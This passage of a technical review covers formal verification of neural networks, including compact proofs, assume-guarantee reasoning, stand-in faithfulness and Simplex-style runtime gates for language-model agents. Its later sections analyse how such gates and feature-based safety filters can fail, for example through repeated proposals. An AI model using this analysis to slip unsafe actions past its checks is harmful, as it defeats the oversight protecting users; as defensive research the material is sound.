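A single error disproves the claim that the circuit is always right, even though 255 correct answers out of 256 would be an excellent result in an ordinary test. The bracket circuit in round A had been perfect on the prompts used to find it, so a perfect score on those prompts does not guarantee correct answers on others.

The bracket circuit in round C was exact only because it kept 340 edges and all 144 attention heads. Somani calls such a graph "effectively unpruned", and it does little to localise the behaviour. The quote circuit had only 17 edges, but it failed on one prompt.

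### Replacing an attention head with a program

Somani then stopped searching for an exact circuit and built one for the quote task. The declared domain was all 1,280 prompts from round C, half for each kind of quotation mark, which left no new prompts for testing.

The selected quote circuit contained two attention heads, labelled 7.11 and 9.0. Somani replaced each with a program head, in which a short program uses the tokens' identities and positions to compute where the head attends. The head no longer multiplies queries by keys, but it still uses learned matrices to determine what information it moves.

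At first, Somani retrained the whole model around the programs. The model eventually made the right decision on every prompt, but removing both programs then changed none of its decisions, so the programs were not responsible for the behaviour they were supposed to explain.

An audit showed that this mostly predated the retraining. When Somani removed both heads from the original model without normalisation, it answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. The model already had a backup route, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2, and the retraining only extended it to the last 24 prompts. Removing the entire selected circuit left 710 correct answers, close to the 640 expected from guessing, which suggests that the backup uses other parts of the same circuit.

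Somani therefore started again from the original model and trained only the matrices inside the program heads. These matrices have no effect when the heads are removed, so training could not create a new way to bypass the programs, although the old backup remained. The resulting model made the right decision on all 1,280 prompts, and on 1,256 with both program heads removed. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from 24.7 to 25.6.

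A final search dropped head 9.0 and left a circuit with three edges:

embedding → first MLP → program head 7.11 → logits

For each prompt, the program's attention pattern is fixed, and Somani could calculate exactly which linear piece each LeakyReLU neuron uses. The whole circuit then reduces to arithmetic with fractions. The verifier proved all four properties in 67 seconds, whereas an earlier method took about eight minutes just to encode one prompt. The smallest certified radius was 0.0151, above the required 0.01.

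### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to a model that Somani designed to be verifiable. It doesn't show that the original model contained a three-edge circuit or that its attention followed the program. The bracket task has no certificate at this scale.

The domain contains only the 1,280 listed prompts. The claim does not hold for all text, since the solver found a very short input outside the domain on which the circuit fails. Somani acknowledges that, with so few prompts, running the circuit on each one would also establish equivalence, apart from rounding errors. The proof adds more for robustness, because it covers infinitely many possible changes to the final residual stream.

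The certificate also compares only two tokens, so it would still hold if the circuit gave a different word a higher logit than either quotation mark.

The most important limit for isolating an unexplained part is that the proof applies only to the circuit with everything else set to zero. In the real model, the other heads and MLPs still run. In tests of the full model on all 1,280 prompts, they didn't change the decision, but Somani did not prove a limit on what they can add. The certified radius would guarantee the decision if the rest of the model always changed each coordinate of the circuit's final output by less than 0.015, but nobody has shown that it does.

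The proof that each edge is necessary has the same limitation. Setting any one of the three edges to zero makes the circuit wrong on all 640 prompts with one kind of quotation mark. But removing both program heads from the full model changes only 24 decisions. A component that is provably necessary in the circuit can therefore be almost unnecessary in the full model.

### Why did the two tasks differ?

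Both tasks require the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and chooses the closing symbol of the same type. Somani therefore concludes that the circuits differ because the model distributes the two behaviours differently, not because one is more complicated than the other. Training rewards correct predictions regardless of where the model computes them, so it doesn't directly favour putting similar computations in similar places.

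That explanation is plausible, but comparing three edges with 340 exaggerates the difference. Somani got the three-edge quote circuit after installing and training a program head, which was never done for the bracket task, and did not test the circuit on new prompts. A fairer comparison is with the quote circuit from round C, which had 17 edges and made one error.

A different search might also have found a smaller exact bracket circuit. In round C, Somani chose circuits first by their smallest margin on any prompt and only then by number of edges. The search also used zero ablation, which can force a circuit to keep extra edges, as in the earlier example of the edge that carries only token positions.

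Even so, the bracket circuits needed more edges in both the small and large models. With only two tasks and so few models, we can't tell whether this is due to the symbols themselves, their frequency in the training text, or chance. Knowing the algorithm was not enough to predict how localised the computation would be, so an analyst who can explain a behaviour still has to measure where the model carries it out.

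## What does a proof cost when part of the network is unexplained?

Somani's proof covers a circuit with the rest of the model switched off. A proof about a whole network also has to cover the parts nobody can explain, and those parts take most of the effort.

If the set of inputs is finite, an analyst can always prove how accurate a network is by running it on every input. This gives an exact answer and requires no understanding of the network, but the amount of computation grows with the number of inputs. With no computation at all, an analyst can say that the accuracy is between 0% and 100%, but that is useless. A middle option is to run the network on half the inputs. If it gets them all right, its accuracy on the full set is at least 50%.

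Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether an explanation of a network allows a better trade-off between the minimum accuracy a proof certifies and the number of operations it requires. A compact proof certifies a useful minimum accuracy with far fewer operations than running the network on every input.

### Grouping inputs into cases

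The experiments used 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random seed to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends mostly to the largest number in the sequence, because raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The last number also slightly affects the output directly through the residual stream.

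Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and doesn't include the time researchers spend studying the network.

To shorten the program, Gross and colleagues sorted the inputs into groups and checked only the hardest cases. In the sequence 12, 50, 30, 20, for example, the right answer is 50, and the 12 and the 30 are distractions. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of 12 and 30 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do if it filled both places. If the network is right on 12, 50, 12, 20, on 30, 50, 30, 20 and on a few similar sequences, it must also be right on the original.

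The program therefore needs to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other number, and it assumes the least favourable order. There are at most 64³ such combinations, or about 262,000. This is called the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

In Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that the cubic proof requires only one insight, that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number. The computation this saves matters more for longer sequences, since each extra number multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. Gross estimated that running every sequence of 20 numbers would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

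### Worst-case ablation

A proof has to make more pessimistic assumptions about the unexplained parts of a network than an ordinary ablation does. For example, the attention scores depend slightly on the order of the numbers. When Gross and colleagues set this dependence to zero, the average accuracy rose only from 99.92% to 99.93%. But like the circuit ablations described earlier, this test doesn't establish a limit on how much harm the dependence could do on a particular input.

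In worst-case ablation, the analyst gives the unexplained parts the most damaging values they could take on any permitted input. If the network still gives the right answer, the explanation is sufficient for that answer, because the real values can't do more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues' search for damaging ablations only approximates the worst case.

Finding the exact worst case can take as much computation as running every input, so the faster programs choose the worst value for each part separately. Like the separate bounds on neurons in the previous section, this gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but the bound may be lower than the true worst case. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the largest number. For one value of that number they add 5 and −5 to the margin, and for another they add −5 and 5. The total is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −10.

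Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. In the example, this gives the correct total of 0. In the real networks, it raised the accuracy that one proof could certify from 35% to 70%, with about the same amount of computation.

### What the cheaper proofs certify

They compared 102 strategies: running every input, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of a sub-cubic proof, which requires less computation. The sub-cubic proofs also group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the most harmful of them is present. The table shows averages over the 151 networks, with operations and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two.

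| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the attention matrix simplified as a whole | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with the attention matrix's factors simplified separately | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |
| The same, with the last number's direct effect also simplified | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

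The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the certified accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. Going from the cubic proof to the sub-cubic proofs reduces the number of operations by a much smaller factor and lowers the certified accuracy much more. Certified accuracy falls because the proofs cover fewer of the inputs the networks get right; the networks' actual accuracy doesn't change.

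The last column counts the values an analyst would still need to fill in to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right about its structure. With no explanation, the analyst needs 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ values in total. Proofs that left fewer values to fill in tended to be shorter.

Gross and colleagues therefore propose using proofs to measure understanding, because a better explanation should give a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly treats compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. Other tests are easier to pass without explaining anything. Gross told Filan that if faithfulness is the only requirement, the whole network is a perfect explanation of itself. The description "It outputs the largest number" is short and almost always true, but it doesn't explain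 how the network finds that number.

### How small leftovers become a large error

The attention scores show why the cheapest proofs certify so little. There is one score for each possible last number and each number it could attend to, which makes a 64-by-64 matrix, M. This matrix is the product of four smaller ones:

M = E₁ Q Kᵀ E₂ᵀ

E₁ and E₂ turn the two numbers into vectors, and Q and K turn those vectors into the queries and keys that attention compares.

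M is close to a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same list. The entries in this list increase with the size of the number being attended to. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and its singular values measure their strength. M's largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the largest piece accounts for nearly all of M.

To use this fact in a proof, the analyst has to show that the rest of M is too small to matter. The cheapest proofs try to do this without multiplying the four factors together:

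1. Split each factor into a main part and a leftover. The leftovers are small and look like random numbers.
2. Consider what happens when the four leftovers are multiplied. Each multiplication sums over 32 dimensions, so each entry of the product is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms.
3. Limit the size of that sum. If the terms are all the same size and have random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 181 times the size of one term. But if the analyst knows only their size, they could all have the same sign, and the total could be 32,768 times the size of one term.

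In this simplified example, the worst case is 181 times larger than the typical one. Gross and colleagues found a similar problem in a real network. They needed to bound the largest difference between two leftover scores in the same row, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention. The true value was about 1.8, but bounding it one factor at a time gave about 97, which is so loose that the accuracy bound becomes trivial. With a tighter method that still avoids multiplying out the factors, they could certify an accuracy of 31.6%.

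Multiplying the leftover matrices together would show how much they cancel. In these networks, that takes only a few hundred thousand multiplications, and Gross told Filan that it would be manageable even with a vocabulary of 50,000. But most networks have nonlinear functions between their matrices. The analyst can't combine those matrices in advance, because the result depends on how the functions respond to each input.

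### Replacing the leftovers with random numbers

In an online discussion of these results, a reader suggested replacing the unexplained part with random numbers that have similar statistical properties, then testing the new network. This would prove nothing about the original network, but the part assumed to be noise would actually be random in the new one.

One of the researchers replied that they had tried this replacement. The error bound for the original leftovers was about four standard deviations worse than the bound for random ones, so the leftovers were not pure noise. The researcher suspected that training on random sequences caused this. Few of these sequences have a small maximum, so training does little to improve how the network handles small numbers.

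The researcher also described very preliminary results from networks trained on modular addition, where replacing the leftovers with random numbers worsened the bounds in much the same way as in the proofs. Explanations that the researchers couldn't prove even though the leftovers were harmless noise seemed fairly rare. If that holds more widely, a failed proof will often mean the explanation has missed something.

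Random replacement also gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Random numbers are very unlikely to line up in the most damaging way, but proving that a specific set of them doesn't is as hard as before.

### Proving a limit for a nonlinear layer

The first networks had no MLPs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, each with a 512-neuron MLP, that add two numbers modulo 59. This works like a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

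Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. The network represents numbers as angles, using a few different frequencies. If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of these frequencies, the neurons for that frequency approximate

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under the curve.

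This explanation makes a short proof possible. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so an analyst can calculate an upper limit on each rectangle's error without running the network on any input. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the proved limits on the relative error were 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the true errors were 3% to 5%. The limits are informative, since a trivial limit would be 100% or more, but they are more than ten times the true errors. Rectangles that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and Yip and colleagues did not know how to account for this with little computation. Their proof also covers only the MLP's error, not the whole network's accuracy.

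Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron. The method usually gave informative limits for these 100.

The same networks show why it is risky to dismiss a small leftover as noise. For most neurons in the main network, one frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in the input, but most neurons also responded weakly to twice that frequency. The main computation gives only a weak signal for some pairs of numbers, and this extra response strengthens the right answer for those pairs. Keeping only each neuron's main frequency would remove that correction. A formula for the main computation alone explained 86% of the variation in the network's output scores, compared with 98% for a formula without the weak spots.

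### When a failed proof exposes a gap in the explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that accounts for both teams' observations.

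Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised network. It calculates how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network, then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network could reduce that lead, as in the worked example of a margin in the first section.

With the new explanation, the idealised network treats every pair symmetrically, so one run gives its lead for all of them. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every pair took 2.20 seconds. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, and close to 0% for most of the others. The program that Wu and colleagues built from one of the earlier explanations certified 0% for every network.

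When Wu and colleagues examined the networks their proof had failed to certify, they found that many did not fit the explanation. In some, for example, a set of weights that should have been constant varied from neuron to neuron. Intervening on a network's internals, a more common test, had been less revealing. They repeated an earlier team's interventions on a network that could not fit that team's explanation, and the effects were still in the direction the team had taken as support.

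A failed proof is still only weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when they turned the earlier explanation into a program.

Gross told Filan that in both this study and the one on finding the largest of four numbers, essentially all of the proof deals with error terms, showing that the real network stays close to an idealised one. Checking the idealised network itself takes very little computation.

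### Attempts to scale up

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder and tests the idea on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features.

The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

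εₗ = Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and tₗ is a limit on the new error it adds. Suppose that every layer can double an error and adds 0.1. Starting from zero, the limit is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve. The real error may stay small throughout, but the proof can't use that fact without a reason why the layers don't magnify it.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. If each neuron responded to only one feature at a time, an analyst could follow each feature through the layer separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron, so the rest counts as error.

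The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on everything except the strongest feature. This raised that feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, or to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

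This makes the stand-in easier to use in a proof, but doesn't change the model. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The formula for feature interactions covers only MLPs, so a full proof would need similar formulas for attention and layer normalisation.

Another approach is to change the model itself. In 2025, Gross told Filan about projects that were trying to remove noise by fine-tuning. This might work for noise that does nothing. But some noise, like the interference that superposition causes, comes from circuits that are useful on other inputs, and removing it would damage those circuits.

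### A remainder that is small but spread everywhere

A remainder spread across many places can be harder to certify than a larger one in a single place. In the first section's example, the proof needed a limit below 1.5, so a single unexplained component with a limit of 1.2 would meet it. Suppose instead that 100 components each leave a remainder of length 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, the combined vector typically has a length of about 1, which is less than the single component's limit. But if nobody can rule out that they all point the same way, the limit is 10 and the proof fails.

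The analyst therefore needs to know how the pieces of a remainder combine. Gross pointed out that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, but confirming this for a particular set means comparing every pair. A set of 100 vectors has 4,950 pairs, and a set of 100,000 has about five billion. Gross suggested arranging the vectors systematically instead, so that a limit on their overlap follows from the arrangement.

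Gross and colleagues also suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of bounding the worst case, which would no longer give a proof. For models as currently deployed, Gross expects useful proofs to do little more than run the model on the inputs and merge those that are nearly identical. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs if developers are willing to retrain a model to match a partial explanation of it, but expects this to be very difficult.

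## How can verified and unverified parts be combined into one guarantee?

The usual way to combine a verified part of a network with an unexplained one is assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have used for decades to verify large systems piece by piece. The analyst proves that one part behaves well whenever its inputs stay in a stated set, then separately shows that the inputs stay in that set.

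Suppose an unexplained front end reads an image and passes two numbers, z₁ and z₂, to a verified part that computes

y = 2z₁ − z₂

The analyst assumes that z₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.6, and z₂ between 0 and 0.5. Then y is at most 1.2, when z₁ is 0.6 and z₂ is 0, and at least −0.7, when z₁ is −0.1 and z₂ is 0.5. If safety requires y to stay below 1.5, the second part meets the requirement as long as z₁ and z₂ stay within the assumed ranges, however the front end computes them.

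The guarantee for the whole network depends on the front end's outputs staying within the assumed ranges. If an unusual image makes the front end output 0.9 and 0, y is 1.8. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that image. The analyst therefore has to prove that the outputs always stay within those ranges, or check them every time the network runs.

Separate ranges for z₁ and z₂ can be too loose, just as a verifier's separate bounds on neurons can. They allow z₁ to be 0.6 while z₂ is 0, even if the front end never produces that pair. If the analyst also knows that z₁ never exceeds z₂ by more than 0.3, then y = z₁ + (z₁ − z₂) can't exceed 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

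### Checking the assumption at run time

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied this approach to a driving network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. They verified only the layers near the output and did not try to explain the earlier ones.

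Cheng and colleagues first needed ranges for the values that enter the verified layers. A verifier can calculate ranges that hold for every possible image, but proofs then fail because of images no camera would capture, such as ones without texture. The researchers instead recorded the values produced by training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. They assumed that values on the road would stay within the recorded limits, and proposed a monitor that raises a warning when one doesn't.

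They also had to state the property they wanted to prove. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise right-hand bends from the same near-output neurons. The verifier proved that no neuron values within the recorded limits would make the classifier output "right-hand bend" while the network steered far to the left. It could not prove that the network would never steer straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and the researchers suspected that the network itself was at fault. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons, as in the example with z₁ and z₂.

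The proof does not cover right-hand bends that the classifier fails to recognise. If these make up 2% of all images, the guarantee holds with a probability of only 98%. For some properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than guessing, probably because the layers near the output had already discarded that information. Moving the boundary between the unverified and verified layers closer to the output therefore leaves less to verify, but also limits which properties of the input the guarantee can refer to.

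### Proving the assumption

An analyst who can prove that the front end stays within the assumed ranges doesn't need a monitor. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) do this for image networks in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*. Their framework, CoVeNN, cuts a network into consecutive pieces and gives each to an existing verifier, because verifying the whole network at once would need more memory than a graphics card has.

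CoVeNN has to find ranges at each cut that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. In one example, the first half of a small network passes two values to the second half:

1. The verifier calculates ranges that certainly hold, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. They are too wide to prove the required property of the second half.
2. CoVeNN samples inputs and finds values only from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4. These ranges are probably too narrow to hold for every input.
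3. CoVeNN tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't confirm them, but its calculation shows how far outside them the values might go.
4. CoVeNN widens the ranges by that amount, to −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. These hold for every permitted input, and the proof for the second half succeeds.

Duong and colleagues tested 20 robustness properties on each of seven networks, allowing up to one hour per property on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

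| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without narrowing the ranges | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

The deepest network had 110 layers. Neither verifier alone could prove any of its 20 properties, but CoVeNN proved 13 of them by splitting the network into three pieces. Of the 140 properties in the study, 42 could not be settled by any tool.

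An unexplained piece hinders this method only if the verifier's ranges for it are too wide. But the networks are convolutional and have no attention, and the largest has 706,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small.

### How closely does a stand-in match its layer?

For language models, an analyst may want to verify claims about an interpretable stand-in and treat its error as the unexplained part. The assumption is then that the error stays small. Ladner and Althoff, whose bound for one layer of GPT-2 appeared in the first section, call this property δ-equivalence. A sparse autoencoder at layer k is δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activation vectors if

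‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

For a transcoder, the condition is

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so no coordinate of the stand-in's output may be off by more than δ. Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in faithful if δ is "sufficiently small", but they don't set a threshold.

For H, they use the smallest box that contains the activations they recorded for a sentence's synonym variants. They then search the box for the worst activation to get a lower limit on the smallest valid δ, and use a verifier to get an upper limit. Both limits rise in the later layers of GPT-2, so the stand-ins do become less accurate there, and the increase is not just a result of loose proofs.

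Verification-aware training adds a penalty on the size of the error region that the verifier computes. Retraining GPT-2's layer 6 autoencoder this way reduced the proved limit by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used fewer features, about 14 at a time instead of 74.

After retraining, the typical limit was still about 50 per coordinate, which is large given that the box of activations typically extended only about 0.7 from its centre along its widest coordinate. Retraining also made the autoencoder less accurate on the original sentences. On very small boxes, extending 0.01 in every direction, retraining raised the typical proved limit from 11 to 30.

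### Do a stand-in's features survive a paraphrase?

A small error is not enough to support a claim about which features are active. For example, a safety filter might refuse any request that activates features related to growing pathogens. Ladner and Althoff tested such features in Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online." Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology. They built a box from the activations of variants of the prompt with one word replaced, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched it for the most damaging point. At the point they found, none of the four biology features was still in the top eight.

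This shows that the filter has no guarantee on this box, but not that writing "somebody" would fool it, because the box also contains activations that no real sentence produces.

The same kind of search, run on five models, measured how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same. In GPT-2's autoencoders, the overlap at the worst layer was equivalent to keeping 8 or 9 of the 20 when the box covered single-word replacements, and about 2 when it covered complete rewordings by another language model. Gemma 2 2B's autoencoders were more stable, keeping the equivalent of about 15 for single-word replacements and 10 for rewordings.

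These results are upper limits, since a better search might find a point where fewer features remain. The verifier gives the lower limit. Even after verification-aware training, it could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features at layer 6 of GPT-2 that they would remain throughout the box.

Some of the change in features may come from GPT-2 rather than the stand-in. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, and an accurate stand-in should show different features if the model's computation changes.

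### Why is it hard to chain the layers?

Each of these proofs covers one layer and assumes that the layer's input stays in its box. To get a guarantee for the whole model, an analyst has to prove that each layer's output always falls inside the next layer's box, as CoVeNN does with its pieces. Ladner and Althoff propose this but have not achieved it. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their box is about five times too small.

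They suggest enlarging the boxes, using more computation for each proof, or retraining parts of the model to make its outputs vary less. Enlarging a box can make the proved limit much looser. When they tested boxes of equal width in every direction at layer 6, widening the boxes from 0.1 to 0.5 on each side of the centre raised the typical proved limit from about 95 to about 18,000, even though they retrained the autoencoder for each width.

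The residual stream makes the problem harder in transformers. In the driving network, the unexplained front end is entirely on one side of the boundary and affects the other side only through a single layer of neurons. In a transformer, all the layers share the stream, so if each contains an unexplained MLP, no cut between layers puts all the unexplained computation on one side. The interface is also very wide. GPT-2 small has 768 values in the stream at each token position, and attention can read from all earlier positions, so the interface for a 100-token prompt has 76,800 values.

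In the previous section's crosscoder example, the error bound grew quickly because each layer could double the error. A layer adds its output, f(x), to the residual stream, x, so an error in x stays in the stream and also affects f(x). If the error changes f(x) by as much as it changed x, and in the same direction, the total error doubles.

If each of 12 layers adds a new error of 0.01 and doubles the error it receives from earlier layers, the total error can reach about 41, and about half of that comes from the first layer's error. If the layers passed errors on without magnifying them, the total would be at most 0.12.

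Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, show how large a combined bound can be in a trained transformer. A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how much a function can magnify any difference between two inputs. They trained transformers whose weights stay within set limits, then combined the bounds for the individual components into a bound for the whole model. One model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token as accurately as an ordinary one (39.4% of the time), but its combined bound was 10²⁶⁴. A similar model with a bound below 10 was right only 21% of the time.

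The accurate model stayed far below this worst case in practice. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues combined bounds with a simple method and note that tighter bounds exist. Their bound also covers every possible input, so a bound for a small declared domain could be far lower. But multiplying the limits for separate layers is not enough on its own.

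### Letting a simple controller take over

A program could also enforce Cheng and colleagues' property more directly, by running the classifier and the network together while the car is driving and rejecting any command to steer far left when the classifier recognises a right-hand bend. The proof adds a guarantee that the program will never need to do this while the neurons stay within their recorded limits. But a system can be safe without any proof about the network if a program can check the output and do something safe when the check fails.

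The Simplex architecture, which safety engineers developed for control systems, combines an unverified controller with a verified one. The complex, unverified controller normally runs the system. The simple, verified controller takes over when the complex one is about to make the system unsafe.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list within a time limit, but not add, remove or alter items. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program runs out of time or its list fails the check, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

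Checking a controller's command is usually harder, because nobody may know what the right command is. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on control laws from the 747. The sophisticated one should keep the aircraft within the conditions the simpler one can handle.

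The switch therefore has to happen before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no controller can prevent a crash. They also describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which works regardless of why a pilot has stopped flying, detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

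Engineers have to verify the check, the simple controller and the switch between the simple and main controllers. This verification doesn't become harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they replace that controller. Sha adds that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part must always act in time.

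An output limiter is a simpler version of the same idea. It forces any excessive output back to the nearest permitted value instead of switching controllers. An analyst could put one inside a neural network. In the first section's margin calculation, the proof failed when the unexplained part could add a vector of length 1.6. Limiting that length to 1.2 would make the proof succeed, provided the explained part still contributes at least 3.0 when it receives the limited values. But the limiter changes the model whenever it acts. If the unexplained part normally adds a vector of length 4 on sentences with rare names, the limiter would remove most of that contribution and could seriously harm the model's predictions.

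### Which properties of a language model can be limited?

Engineers already use the Simplex architecture with learned systems. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, learned agents make proposals, validated solvers are the verified alternative, and a rules engine decides between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because complete verification of realistic systems is still infeasible.

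For a language model, the method works best when a short program can decide whether an output is acceptable.

| A simple program can check | No simple program can check |
|---|---|
| Whether the model uses only permitted tools | Whether it uses them for what the user intended |
| Whether a payment is below a limit | Whether the payment is a good idea |
| Whether a file has the right format | Whether the statements in it are true |
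| Whether a robot stays below a speed limit | Whether the robot's plan respects a patient's wishes |
| Whether a formal proof is valid | Whether advice could harm the person who receives it |

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose combining three checks for agents built on language models. The first compares the agent's plan with the user's instructions and rules. The second checks whether the system is certified for current conditions. The third enforces physical limits, such as speed, while the agent acts. Each check assumes that the one before it worked. The resulting guarantee is a probability. If each check holds with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that translating informal intentions into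 something a program can check is still an open problem.

Developers can use another AI model to judge properties that a simple program can't check, but that model also makes mistakes. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which covers agents that change cloud computing systems, a gate enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement of what a change means remains probabilistic.

Repeated attempts make such mistakes more dangerous. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals. If every proposal is unsafe, the gate's errors are independent, and the model keeps trying until one passes, the gate has a 40% chance of accepting an unsafe proposal within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50, even if the model isn't trying to defeat it.

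To prevent this, the gate can fix the complete set of permitted actions before it receives any proposals. If there is at most a 5% chance that the set contains anything unsafe, the chance of an unsafe action at that step is at most 5%, however many proposals the model makes. Wan and colleagues prove that a bound that holds for every possible model requires a set like this. The set is easy to define for payments, where it is every amount up to the payment limit, but nobody knows how to define the set of all harmless answers to a medical question.

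A gate is also limited by the information it receives. Suppose a student and an attacker send the same request, and the gate should allow only the student's. A theorem by Wan and colleagues implies that if the gate has at most a 5% chance of allowing the attacker's request, it has at most a 5% chance of allowing the student's. A better gate would need more information about who is asking.

The other requirement is a safe alternative. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them split between two systems. For such tasks, the gate has to check before each step that a simple program could still finish or undo the job. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting these safety methods to language-model agents an open question, partly because the agents fail through errors in probabilistic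 reasoning instead of the hardware faults and explicit logic errors that engineers are used to.

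## Can estimated probabilities replace proofs?

The Alignment Research Center considers provable guarantees for large neural networks unworkable in the long term, because a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts. It proposes estimating what the unexplained part does instead of bounding it. An estimate can be wrong, but it can also be much closer to the true value than a proven bound.

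### Treating the unexplained part as noise

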